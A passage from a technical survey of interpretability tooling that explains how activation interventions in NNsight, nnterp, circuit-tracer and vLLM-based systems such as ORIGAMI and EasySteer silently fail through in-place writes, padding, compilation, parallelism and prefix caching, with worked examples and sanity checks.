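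| Changed record | A later in-place write alters a saved value | Rarely | Arrays that programs cannot change in place, as in JAX |
| Shifted positions | Padding moves the tokens | No | Positions that the program computes from the padding mask |
| First step only | The code runs once although generation takes many passes | No | Hooks, which run in every pass |
| Code that never runs | Compilation or a replaced module bypasses the intervention | Usually for reads, rarely for writes | Coroutines, where the program waits for the site |

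The papers introducing pyvene, NNsight, Penzai, TDHook, MURANO and effecax do not compare how often users make these errors in different designs. The table therefore shows which errors a design can prevent, but does not estimate how many it would prevent in practice.

### Leftover state, wrong sites and wrong order

The objection to global state in hooks also applies to some NNsight features. Its `model.edit()` block stores an intervention for later runs. By default, it returns an edited version of the model and leaves the original unchanged. With `inplace=True`, it changes the model itself, and every later trace includes the edit until the researcher calls `clear_edits()`, according to NDIF's guide. A notebook cell run an hour ago can therefore ablate a layer in an unrelated experiment. Similarly, in a serving system, cached keys and values from a steered request can affect later requests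 that reuse them.

Choosing the wrong side of a normalisation step changes both the strength and the reach of an intervention. Many models divide the residual stream by its root mean square before each block. For $(3, 4)$ this is about 3.54, so the block receives $(0.85, 1.13)$, ignoring learned scaling factors. Adding $2d$ with $d = (1, 0)$ has a different effect on each side:

| Where the code adds $2d$ | Stream | Input to the block |
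|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | (5, 4) | (1.10, 0.88) |
| After normalisation | (3, 4) | (2.85, 1.13) |

Adding a steering vector after normalisation makes its effect far too strong for that block and leaves it out of the residual stream that later blocks read. Giving the arrays before and after normalisation separate names helps a reader notice the mistake, but none of the designs can detect which array the researcher meant to change.

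A related error occurs in the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into token predictions. The nnsight example applies the model's final normalisation and then its output matrix. Code that omits the normalisation still returns a score for every token, but the most likely token can change. This is because GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, as well as rescaling the vector. Omitting a step that only rescaled the vector would change the scores but not the most likely token.

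When interventions run as coroutines, a program that requests layer 2 and then layer 1 fails with an error. Two writes at the same site in the wrong order raise no error, since both orders are legitimate experiments. Order also matters for automatic recording. NNsight's `tracer.cache()` has to come before the interventions in the code, but it stores the values as they are after the interventions. In NDIF's example, the cached output of a zeroed layer consists of zeros, so a researcher who wanted the original activation would get the ablated one.

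### Changed records and shifted positions

This code tries to record a layer's output before and after an ablation:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    before = model.transformer.h[0].output.save()
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0
    after = model.transformer.h[0].output.save()
```

If code saves a layer's output with `.output.save()` and then overwrites that output with zeros in place, the saved value also becomes zero, because `save` keeps a reference to the array. The difference between the values saved before and after the edit is then zero, as if the layer's output had been zero all along. Saving a copy with `.output.clone().save()` before the edit fixes this. PyTorch hooks have the same problem when one hook appends an array to a list and a later hook modifies that array in place. PyTorch raises an error if an in-place write destroys a value that the backward pass needs,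 but experiments without gradients don't trigger this error. JAX arrays are immutable, so an update produces a new array and leaves the old one unchanged.

Left padding can make the same index refer to different token positions in different prompts. Suppose a batch contains prompts of 4 and 12 tokens, with eight padding tokens to the left of the shorter one. Index 8 then refers to the first token of the shorter prompt and the ninth token of the longer one, so a write to `[:, 8]` acts on unrelated words.

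The other problem affects the activations. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position. If the program pads on the left and numbers the slots from zero, the shorter prompt's first token receives the vector for position 8, and its activations differ from those in an unpadded run. Hugging Face therefore recommends padding GPT-2's inputs on the right, but steering code that selects the last row during generation needs padding on the left. A program can avoid both problems by padding on the left and supplying position numbers that start from zero at the first real token.

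Activations at padding tokens are meaningless, and they can change between software versions. The forum thread *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* describes a left-padded input whose values at padding positions changed after an upgrade, which changed the scores of a classifier that used the model's output. In a similar thread, *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, the printed entries for the last real token are the same before and after the upgrade, apart from rounding. One reply attributes the difference between versions to changes in masking and attention that the release notes did not mention.

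Mean ablation and most steering vectors start from an average over activations. If the average includes padding positions, it depends on the length of the longest prompt in each batch and on the installed version of the library. The program has to use the padding mask to exclude those positions.

### Code that runs once or never

A hook runs in every forward pass until someone removes it, whereas a line in a coroutine normally runs once. This matters for an NNsight block that generates text:

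```python
with model.generate(prompt, max_new_tokens=20):
    model.transformer.h[12].output[:, -1] += v
```

NDIF's guide describes such code in two incompatible ways. According to one comment, interventions apply to all generation steps by default. In another example, the same kind of access returns the activation for the first token, and the researcher has to call `.next()` for each later one. The second description is consistent with how workers wait for values. If it is correct, the code above steers only the prefill pass.

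The generated text would still differ somewhat from the unsteered text, because the first new token may change and all later tokens use the altered entries in the key-value cache. The researcher would see a weak effect and might attribute it to the steering vector. Translating an experiment from hooks to coroutines can introduce this error, and an explicit loop over `tracer.iter` avoids it.

Compilation can prevent an intervention from running. According to AWS's *Tensor Capture Design*, which covers models on Amazon's chips, `torch.compile` returns immediately and postpones compilation until the first forward pass. Hooks registered before this pass become part of the compiled program, but a hook registered later is missing from it and so may never run. By the same logic, removing a hook after compilation may leave its effect in place.

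Replacing part of a model can also keep hooks from running. The Transformers library, which most researchers use to load their models, collects attention weights and hidden states with its own hooks, which it attaches to particular module classes. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that if a programmer swaps in a faster attention class and builds the model directly, these hooks "will never fire" until the program updates the list of classes. The standard loading function updates the list automatically.

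NNsight users can accidentally skip hooks when they add their own module, such as a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features. Calling the module inside a trace skips its hooks unless the call includes `hook=True`. NNsight skips them by default so that researchers can apply the output matrix to a middle layer without triggering other interventions.

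A read that never runs usually causes a visible failure, because a later line needs the missing value. Oryx's wrong probability densities were an exception. A write that never runs leaves the model unmodified and working normally, so the researcher concludes that the intervention has no effect.

### One line that changed its meaning

GPT-2's layers used to return a tuple, Python's fixed list of values, with the hidden state as item 0. They now return a plain array (see the section on coroutines). In nnsight's documentation for version 0.6.2, the line `model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:] = 0` zeroes the first layer's output. In the documentation for version 0.8.4, the line omits the `[0]` after `output`.

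For a batch of 32 prompts with 10 tokens each, and activations of width 768, old code has these effects:

| Code | If the layer returns a tuple | If the layer returns an array |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Activations of all prompts, [32, 10, 768] | Activations of the first prompt, [10, 768] |
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Ablates the layer for all prompts | Ablates it for the first prompt only |
| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Ablates the last token of every prompt | Zeroes one of the 768 entries at every token of the first prompt |
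| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | Ablates the last token of every prompt | Raises an error, since the array has only two axes |

The last two rows differ by a redundant colon, which happens to determine whether the researcher learns of the mistake.

If ablating the layer lowers the logit difference by 3 on each prompt, the correct average effect is 3. With the second line of the table and the new return type, 31 of the 32 prompts run normally, so the measured average effect is $3/32 \approx 0.09$. The researcher would conclude that the layer hardly matters. With a single prompt, the first prompt is the whole batch and the line works as before, so a quick test on one example passes, but the error grows with batch size.

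The return type also makes the test on fake tensors ineffective. A write such as `output[0][:, 10] = 0` should fail this test if the text is too short. But when the layer returns an array, the index 10 applies to the axis of length 768, so the test succeeds for any text.

Upgrading Transformers can change what an NNsight script does, even if NNsight stays at the same version, because NNsight gives researchers whatever a layer returns. A layer used to return a tuple because it could pass on attention weights along with the hidden state, and each model's code collected these extra values from layer to layer. Hugging Face's documentation describes the current design, in which hooks collect these values and a layer can return just its hidden state.

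Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, dates the change to Transformers 4.54 for the Llama and Qwen models and reports that it caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but does not say how many. He does not mention GPT-2, whose layers may have changed in another release. Hugging Face's *transformers 4.54.0* announces the refactoring and states that the functionality remains. None of the six breaking changes it lists concerns the return type of layers. Code that only calls the whole model did not break, but interventions depend on internal details that a library's developers are free to change without notice.

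A researcher can make the code independent of the version by handling both cases and checking the number of axes:

```python
h = out[0] if isinstance(out, tuple) else out
assert h.ndim == 3      # prompt, position, width
```

### Tests when a model loads

The library nnterp performs this kind of check for its users. It is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives the modules of different architectures the same names. For example, the list of layers is always called `layers`. The accessor `model.layers_output[5]` always reads or writes the array of hidden states, whether or not the layer returns it inside a tuple. Dumas tested nnterp on more than 50 model variants.

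When a model loads, nnterp runs four tests:

1. The outputs of modules have the expected shapes.
2. Attention probabilities sum to one.
3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality.

According to Dumas, the tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day of its release. The second test checks that each row of attention weights sums to one. To reach these weights, nnterp relies on the names of local variables inside the model's code, which a new release can rename. If the library picked up the attention block's output instead, the array's shape might not reveal the mistake, but its rows would almost certainly not sum to one. The third test detects writes that never run.

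Dumas describes these as sanity checks that cannot guarantee correctness. An array from the wrong side of a normalisation step has the right shape and affects the output, so it would pass the first and third tests. The tests also check only the library's access to the model, not the experiment a researcher builds with the library.

### Errors inside an analysis tool

Researchers' tools also introduce errors into their results. The library circuit-tracer draws graphs of how features inside a model influence each other and the output. It relies on transcoders, small networks that approximate an MLP block using features that are easier to interpret. The graph's error nodes represent the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's. When these nodes are large, the features explain little of the model's behaviour.

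The release notes in Decode Research's *circuit-tracer* describe two bugs that version 0.3.1 fixed on January 14, 2026. One concerned skip transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from the block's input to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x, \qquad \text{error} = y - \hat{y}.$$

Here $f(x)$ holds the features, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns them into an output. The code omitted the skip connection when it computed the error. Suppose the block's output is a single number, 10, and the features contribute 6 and the skip connection 3. The true error is $10 - 6 - 3 = 1$, but the code would compute $10 - 6 = 4$. As a result, error nodes and their outgoing connections were too large in graphs made with skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. A reader of these graphs would have underestimated how much the transcoder explained.

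The other bug affected the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. Their prompts begin with four fixed tokens that the transcoders were not trained on, so the library was supposed to set the error nodes at these positions to zero, but it did so only at the first. In version 0.4.0, from February, Decode Research added a check that raises an error if a prompt for these models does not begin with the expected markers. The four-position rule depends on this format, which the library had not checked before.

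Both bugs left the graphs looking normal. The release notes don't include the size of the changes in real graphs or the number of published results affected. Version 0.3.0, released six days before the fixes, added tests to check that the library gives identical results with TransformerLens and NNsight. These tests are good at finding a wrong site or a missing write in one backend, but they can't detect an incorrect formula that both backends share.

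### Correct code and invalid inference

Researchers can also draw invalid conclusions from code that works as intended, and debugging will not correct these. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of backup heads. If a head adds $X$ to a logit and other heads make up for 70% of the loss when it is ablated, as one earlier study found, a correctly implemented ablation lowers the logit by only $0.3X$. Reading this drop as the head's normal contribution would be a mistake regardless of the library used.

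Some choices fall between the two categories. Meng and colleagues' experiment, which pyvene reproduces, adds noise to the tokens naming a landmark until the model no longer gives the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda report that Zhang and Nanda found the model recovers the correct completion with slightly less noise. Two groups that implement nominally the same experiment can therefore get different results because they chose different noise levels, even if neither has a bug.

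More generally, patching can put the model into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent. For example, suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 5 around the origin. Copying the first number from the activation $(5, 0)$ into the activation $(0, 5)$ gives $(5, 5)$, which is about 7.07 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates must eventually leave the region of natural activations unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

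They then measured three common methods on real models: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of the distributed alignment search described earlier. In each case, the modified activations were further from the natural ones than samples of natural activations were from each other. This deviation alone does not invalidate the methods. If the next layer multiplies a natural activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the deviation $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the rest of the model is unaffected.

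Other deviations activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a circuit with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4).$$

Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the activations of class B gives the last two rows:

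| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both decisions to A. In the first steered case, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how the circuit normally recognises class A, even though the changed decisions seem to confirm that the vector represents it.

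Grant and colleagues point out that moving the steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural activations of class A removes the effect. That point is their average, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and the circuit also gives it a score of 0. The network may therefore not classify an average of natural activations from a class as a member of that class, which is also a reason for caution with mean ablation.

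A side effect may appear only in some contexts, so a test in one context can miss it. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a layer that can also choose a third class, C, depending on unit 3 and a context value. When the context value is 0.5, the first steered activation still gives A. When it is 0.9, the same activation gives C, although no natural activation gives C at that value.

Grant and colleagues partly remedy the divergence between patched and natural activations by adding a term to the alignment's training loss. The term penalises the distance between the patched activation and an average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the method's accuracy. In an artificial task, training on a variant of the term alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared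 with 0.032 for ordinary training, and slightly higher accuracy. Alignments with less divergence also tended to work better on classes left out of training. The method reduces all deviations, harmful or not, and they have no general way to tell the two apart. They recommend reporting the divergence and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

### Checks that work under any design

An identity intervention reads an activation and writes the same values back. The model's output must stay the same. On its own this is a weak test, because a write that never runs also passes it. It needs a counterpart that makes a large change. In the code below, `run` stands for the researcher's own function, which applies `edit` at the chosen site and returns the logits:

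```python
clean = run(tokens)
same  = run(tokens, edit=lambda h: h.clone())
loud  = run(tokens, edit=lambda h: h + 10 * noise)

assert torch.equal(clean, same)
print((clean != loud).any(-1))    # one entry per prompt and position
assert torch.equal(clean, run(tokens))
```

On hardware that does not repeat calculations exactly, `torch.allclose` with a small tolerance can replace `torch.equal`.

The printed table shows where the intervention had an effect. If the code is supposed to change a whole layer, every entry should be true. In the example with the tuple, only the first row would be true. A write to position 5 should leave positions 0 to 4 unchanged and affect position 5 and usually those after it. If a vector steers one of two prompts, only that prompt's row should contain true entries. Noise is a better value to write than NaN. NaN is easy to find in the output, but the attention mask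 does not reliably contain it, because adding minus infinity to a NaN score still gives NaN. This can spoil the results at earlier positions too.

The last line runs the unmodified model again to detect leftover state. This check is also worth running at the end of a long notebook, using the `clean` saved at the start.

Patching code can be checked against a known result. If the program copies the residual stream at every position from a source run into a base run of the same length, all later layers receive the same input as in the source run, so the logits must equal the source's. If the code accidentally patches the normalised copy that enters an attention block, the base run's own residual stream still reaches later layers, and the logits will differ. This test is one of the few that can detect a patch applied on the wrong side of a normalisation step.

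To find padding errors, a researcher can run each prompt alone and again in a padded batch, then check that the logits at the real tokens match apart from rounding. An even simpler check is to print the text of the token at each selected position, which catches mistakes such as counting from one instead of zero.

A counter in the intervention function can record how often it runs during generation. Producing 20 tokens with a key-value cache takes one prefill pass and 19 decode passes, so a function that steers every new token at one layer should run 20 times.

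## Running interventions in serving systems

A serving system, such as the widely used open-source vLLM or SGLang, runs one copy of a model for many users at once. The techniques that make these systems fast break five assumptions behind research tools: the batch contains only the researcher's own prompts, Python runs at every layer, the program stores every activation, each activation is in one place, and the model computes every prompt from scratch.

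### One batch for all requests

With continuous batching, the system assembles a new batch for every forward pass. Requests in prefill contribute many tokens and requests in decode contribute one each. As Blum and colleagues explain, the system joins them all into one flat array of shape [tokens, width]. A batch with a new five-token prompt and two requests in decode looks like this:

| Rows | Request | Phase |
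|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | A | Prefill |
| 5 | B | Decode |
| 6 | C | Decode |

This array holds seven tokens from three users' requests and has no axis for prompts. In a research script, `h[:, -1] = 0` ablates the last token of every prompt. Here it zeroes the last entry of each token's vector, which changes all three requests without raising an error.

The code must therefore look up where each request starts. With the boundaries `start = [0, 5, 6, 7]`, the newest token of request `i` is in row `start[i + 1] - 1`. Prompts of different lengths need no padding, which removes the main difficulty of task 3, where the program steers only one of two prompts. But by default, vLLM also splits long prompts into chunks and processes each chunk in a separate pass. The last row of request A may then hold a token from the middle of its prompt, and code that steers the last row acts once per chunk.

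Rows also shift between passes. When B finishes, C can move up to row 5, so a program that stores decisions by row number would apply B's decision to C.

### Recorded GPU work

Serving systems avoid the overhead of eager execution by recording the GPU operations of a forward pass once, as a CUDA graph, and later replaying the whole sequence. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, vLLM by default replays a graph of the full pass if every request in the batch is in decode. If some are in prefill, it replays the pass in pieces and usually runs attention eagerly between them. It records graphs for a range of batch sizes, pads each batch to a recorded size, and falls back to eager execution if no graph fits.

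A replay repeats the same operations on the same memory addresses, and no Python code runs between them. If a hook is active during recording, its additions and multiplications become part of the graph, but a line that appends to a Python list does not run again during replay. If the researcher later assigns a new array to `v`, the variable that holds the steering vector, the graph still reads from the old address. To change the vector, the program has to copy the new numbers into the existing array.

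If a researcher registers a hook after the graphs are recorded, none of them will include it. The hook might still run when a batch falls back to eager execution, so it could steer a request in one pass but not in the next.

The line `if on.any()` in the NNsight version of task 2, conditional steering, can't be part of a CUDA graph, because the CPU would have to wait for a GPU result before choosing a branch. SGLang's *Breakable CUDA Graph* lists such waiting and dynamic control flow among the operations a graph can't capture. SGLang lets programmers break the graph at chosen points and run ordinary code between the segments, which keeps most of the speed if there are few breaks.

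### Activations that are missing or divided

Both serving systems normally use FlashAttention-style fused attention kernels. These kernels never store the full array of attention weights, so a monitor that relies on the weights cannot read them.

Other activations exist only in parts, because large models don't fit on one GPU. Tensor parallelism divides each layer's matrices among several GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and an operation called all-reduce adds these results so every GPU has the full residual stream.

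The number of GPUs that should apply an intervention depends on where it acts. Every GPU must apply a change to the residual stream, or their copies will diverge. A change to a block's output before the all-reduce should run on only one GPU, because the all-reduce sums the partial outputs. If four GPUs each add $v$, the sum contains $4v$. Inside the blocks, each GPU holds only some of the attention heads and MLP values, so index 5 refers to a different MLP value on each GPU.

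Pipeline parallelism instead places different layers on different GPUs. In task 2, the comparison at layer 12 and the writes at layers 15 to 23 may then run on different machines, so the decision has to be sent between them.

### Cached prefixes

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. Prefix caching saves the keys and values for this text and reuses them in later requests. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the system divides the key-value cache into blocks and identifies each full block by a hash, a code that it computes from three things:

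- the tokens in the block
- the hash of the previous block
- extra values, such as the ID of a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights), the hash of an image, or a "salt" that the user can supply

The extra values in the hash do not include interventions on activations, so two requests with the same tokens get the same hash even if only one is steered.

Suppose that each block holds four tokens and that two requests begin with the same four. The activation at layer 12 is $(3, 4)$ at each of these positions. The first request adds $2d$ to each activation, where $d = (1, 0)$, so layer 13 computes its cached values from $(5, 4)$. For simplicity, assume that these values equal the activations and that the next token gives equal weight to all four positions. The next token then receives $(5, 4)$ from attention.

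The second request is the unsteered control. It reuses the cached block, so its next token also receives $(5, 4)$, although the correct value is $(3, 4)$. The steering has reached the control through the cache, which shrinks the measured difference between the two requests. The result also depends on which request the server processes first. If the control arrives first, the steered request reuses a clean block and wrongly receives $(3, 4)$.

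Steering only the generated tokens doesn't solve the problem, because vLLM also caches full blocks that contain generated text. Each new request in a conversation includes the earlier answers, so an unsteered follow-up can reuse the keys and values cached from a steered answer.

Probes have a related difficulty. The model doesn't recompute cached positions, so an ordinary hook receives no activations for them.

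Researchers can turn off prefix caching or use vLLM's cache salt. vLLM adds the salt to the hash of the first block, and since each block's hash depends on the one before, only requests with the same salt can share blocks. The developers introduced it to stop users from inferring what others had sent from response times. Giving each combination of interventions its own salt would also stop steered and unsteered requests from sharing blocks, but the server would have to compute the shared text once per combination.

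### Apps in ORIGAMI

ORIGAMI, the extension of vLLM by Blum and colleagues, handles most of these problems by restricting what a researcher can write. It calls an intervention or a probe an app. Of the 20 published methods in the survey behind its design, eight write unconditionally, seven only read, and five write if a condition holds. Four of the seven reads need attention scores. An app has four properties:

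| Property | Choices |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Read, write or conditional write |
| Condition | None, the presence of certain tokens, or a signal from the model's activations or router |
| Submodule | A location inside the layer, such as the MLP block's output |
| Layers | One, several or all |

Only mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral have a router. The language specifies where and when an app acts, while kernels, which are small GPU programs, do the arithmetic. ORIGAMI includes 15 kernels, and developers can add their own.

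Task 2 takes two kernels. One compares the activation with the stored vector `c`, and the other adds the refusal vector `r`:

```python
steer = SteerLogic(r)
similar = CosSim(c, 0.5)
refuse = (m.write(steer.run)
    .layer[15:23].submodule("mlp.post")
    .cond(similar.layer([12]).submodule("mlp.post")))
```

Blum and colleagues describe `[15:23]` as layers 15 to 23, whereas an ordinary Python slice would stop at 22. They also describe the comparison as reading the hidden state, but their list of locations defines this submodule as the MLP block's output. The difference doesn't matter for the write, because the block's output is added to the residual stream anyway, but it matters for the comparison, because `c` has to come from the same array that the kernel reads.

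The app then goes through these steps:

1. Before serving starts, the compiler checks the app and inserts its kernel calls into vLLM's code for the model.
2. vLLM records the model and the app together in its CUDA graphs.
3. In each pass, the comparison kernel at layer 12 writes one decision per token into a reserved area of GPU memory.
4. The steering kernels at layers 15 to 23 read these decisions and add `r` where they are true.

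The decisions never go to the CPU, so the graph can run without interruption. As the task requires, each token gets its own decision.

ORIGAMI's compiler rejects an app that names an unknown kernel, leaves out an argument or requests a location that the model doesn't have. It also rejects a conditional write unless the condition comes from an earlier layer. If a developer makes a write at layer 15 depend on a comparison at layer 20, the compiler reports the error before any user sends a request. NNsight finds the same mistake only when the code runs. ORIGAMI's rule is slightly too strict. It forbids a write to a layer's MLP block from depending on the output of that layer's attention block, even though the model could compute them in the right order.

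If several apps act on the same layer, they run in the order the developer lists them. For task 1, the list `[ablate, probe, steer]` gives the correct reading of 0 and sends $(2, 4)$ to the next layer. Swapping two entries takes effect only after the compiler runs again. The same list applies to every layer, so if one app should act before another at layer 12 and after it at layer 20, the developer has to split one of them into two apps.

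### Selecting apps for each request

ORIGAMI stores the choice of apps in a bitmask, an array with one bit for each pair of request and app. Before every pass, the runtime fills in the bits for the current batch. If only request B in the earlier example uses a steering app, the app's bits for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, and its kernel changes only row 5 of the seven. The graph doesn't change because the bitmask always has the same memory address.

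This covers most of task 3, except for leaving the earlier prompt tokens alone. The documented conditions don't include a token's position or phase, so a developer would have to write a kernel that checks it.

An operator can also switch an app off for everyone. The runtime then disables the app's operations in the recorded graphs, which takes microseconds. Without this feature, vLLM has to restart and record its graphs again, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B.

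Switching off interventions also frees memory. The savings are largest for sparse autoencoders, which occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs in an experiment with Llama-3.1-70B. Disabling their kernels raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Giving their memory to the key-value cache raised it by another 20%, because the server could then process about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

### Reading attention scores

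For apps that need attention scores, ORIGAMI replaces FlashAttention with a modified kernel called FlashInspect. Both kernels process the keys in blocks and keep a running total of the exponentiated scores. A key's final attention weight is its exponentiated score divided by the final total. FlashAttention discards each block's scores, while FlashInspect keeps those whose share of the running total is at least a threshold $\tau$.

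If $\tau = 0.2$ and the first block has exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, the running total is 4 and the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the kernel keeps both keys. The next block has one key with a score of 16, which raises the total to 20. The final weights are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.8, and a second kernel removes the first two keys from the list. Since the total only grows, a key's share can only fall, so the first kernel never misses a key that ends up above the threshold.

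The weights for one token sum to one, so at most $1/\tau$ of them (five in this example) can reach $\tau$, and so the list stays short even if the text is long. The temporary list can be longer, and if it overflows, ORIGAMI marks the output as incomplete.

With 16,000-token prompts and 2,000 generated tokens, FlashInspect increased the average time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for computing the scores a second time. Apps can read the weights this way but not patch them, because the list is complete only after attention has finished.

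### Measured costs

Blum and colleagues tested nine apps on four models with 8 to 123 billion parameters. Each run sent 250 prompts from real conversations to the server as fast as it would accept them. Each request had 512 input and 128 output tokens. The smaller models ran on two Nvidia A100 GPUs and the largest on eight. The baseline was vLLM 0.11.1 with CUDA graphs.

Running a single app reduced throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by 1.84% on average. Apps that write at every layer slowed processing the most, and a probe at one layer was among those that slowed it the least. Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some apps than without them, which Blum and colleagues traced to a change in how the data was aligned in memory. Differences of a percent or so between apps may therefore have little to do with the work the apps perform.

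With six apps active at once, the reported throughput is 9.7% below plain vLLM, but the speeds given for the same experiment, 7,435 tokens per second with no apps and 6,815 with all six, amount to a loss of 8.3%. Running sparse autoencoders on five layers slowed generation more, increasing the time between tokens by 13.5% to 42.8%.

The comparison with research tools used Llama-3.1-8B with a vector added at one layer. The last column applies the percentages to a server that needs 10 milliseconds per token:

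| Tool | Increase in time between tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | 1.2% | 10.1 ms |
| NNsight | 154% | 25.4 ms |
| TransformerLens | 443% | 54.3 ms |

Adding a vector takes little computation, so almost all of the extra time in the last two rows comes from running the model without CUDA graphs and other optimisations. TransformerLens doesn't run inside vLLM, and Blum and colleagues ran it only once. The figures measure the slowdown from leaving the optimised system, which a researcher running a single prompt may not notice.

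ORIGAMI gives each app its own memory area but doesn't prevent a faulty kernel from writing into another app's area. It also doesn't check whether custom kernels are safe to record in a graph. It can't yet apply different apps to requests that share a cached prefix, the situation in which steering leaked into the control, as described above. Developers also have to mark the locations by hand for each new architecture.

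### Other tools for vLLM

vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, attaches PyTorch hooks inside the server. Cooney's *vLLM-lens* documents the interface, in which the user sends interventions along with the request:

```python
extra_args = {
    "output_residual_stream": [20],
    "apply_steering_vectors": [SteeringVector(
        activations=v, layer_indices=[12], scale=2.0)]}
```

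The hooks look up where each request starts and ends in the flat batch and change only that request's rows. With tensor parallelism, steering runs on every GPU, but recording runs on only one because every GPU has the same copy of the residual stream. The plugin also supports pipeline parallelism. Users can restrict a vector to certain positions, but they have to change the plugin's source code to do anything beyond reading and steering the residual stream.

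In the developers' own benchmark, generating 1,000 completions from a 30-billion-parameter model took about 20% longer when the plugin saved one layer's activations than with plain vLLM. The plugin also ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 GPUs.

NNsight also has a vLLM runtime. In NDIF's examples, the user loads the model with `VLLM(...)` instead of `LanguageModel(...)` and then writes the same kind of trace, with ordinary Python code and a loop over generated tokens. The argument `tensor_parallel_size` sets the number of GPUs. In a test by the vLLM-Lens developers, version 0.6.3 of this runtime was 10.6 times slower than their plugin. In a provisional test of a later development version, the two were equally fast on one GPU, but NNsight was 1.9 times slower on four. Blum and colleagues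 don't specify whether their figure of 154% concerns this runtime. None of these tests covers NNsight 0.8.4.

EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is a steering library built on vLLM. Each request carries a configuration of vectors, layers and triggers. A trigger can be a token, a position or a phase (prefill or decode), so a user can steer only during decode. If two vectors act on the same position, the user chooses whether to add them or to give one priority.

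They measured the overhead on a single GPU with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Steering all 28 layers reduced batch throughput by 12.3% for short outputs and 6.5% for long ones. Without batching, applying three vectors at every layer slowed the generation of short outputs by 34%, from 67.8 to 44.4 tokens per second, although they describe the overhead as consistently modest.

Blum and colleagues found a much higher cost for EasySteer, depending on the mode:

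| EasySteer mode | What it can run | Cost in Blum and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the CUDA graph | Simple steering with one vector | Close to ORIGAMI's |
| Split graph, with Python between the pieces | More complex steering | Up to 39% lower throughput |
| Eager | The four steering apps they tried | 56% to 82% lower throughput |

The gap between the two groups' results probably comes from the baseline. Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer with vLLM running CUDA graphs. Xu and colleagues call their baseline "native vLLM" but don't say whether it used CUDA graphs. If it ran in eager mode, without CUDA graphs, it was already slow, and steering would add little overhead.

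*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, April 2026) uses the DeepSpeed library instead of vLLM and puts wrappers around the layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters. With tensor parallelism over four GPUs, the wrappers save the newest token's activation at every layer and can add a steering vector. For the logit lens, the program converts the saved activations into token predictions only after generation ends, so it doesn't have to store a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step.

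The paper reports a speed-up of up to 41 times, with Llama-3.1-8B generating 100 tokens in 4 seconds instead of 166. But the slower program was the paper's own reimplementation of an older tool, and it reran the model for each layer. The paper includes no run without wrappers, so their overhead is unknown, and it gives no measurements to support its claim that steering doesn't reduce throughput. It also gives two different times for 1,500 tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model, 75 seconds in the text and 61.3 in a table, and lists steering results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers.

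| Tool | Interface | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | Apps with four properties | Tensor |
| vLLM-Lens | Vectors and layer numbers sent with a request | Tensor and pipeline, among others |
| NNsight on vLLM | Python code in a trace | Tensor |
| EasySteer | Vectors, layers and triggers sent with a request | Tensor, in Blum and colleagues' tests |
| Desai and colleagues | Wrappers around layers | Tensor |

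*vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) describes another plugin, which reads its instructions from a configuration file. Its intended uses include steering models and detecting adversarial prompts from attention patterns.

### Getting activations out of the server

Since version 0.18.0, vLLM itself can save hidden states. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model produce 268 MB for a text of 8,000 tokens, far too much to include in a response. The feature therefore stores the states in the same paged memory as the key-value cache and then writes them to disk.

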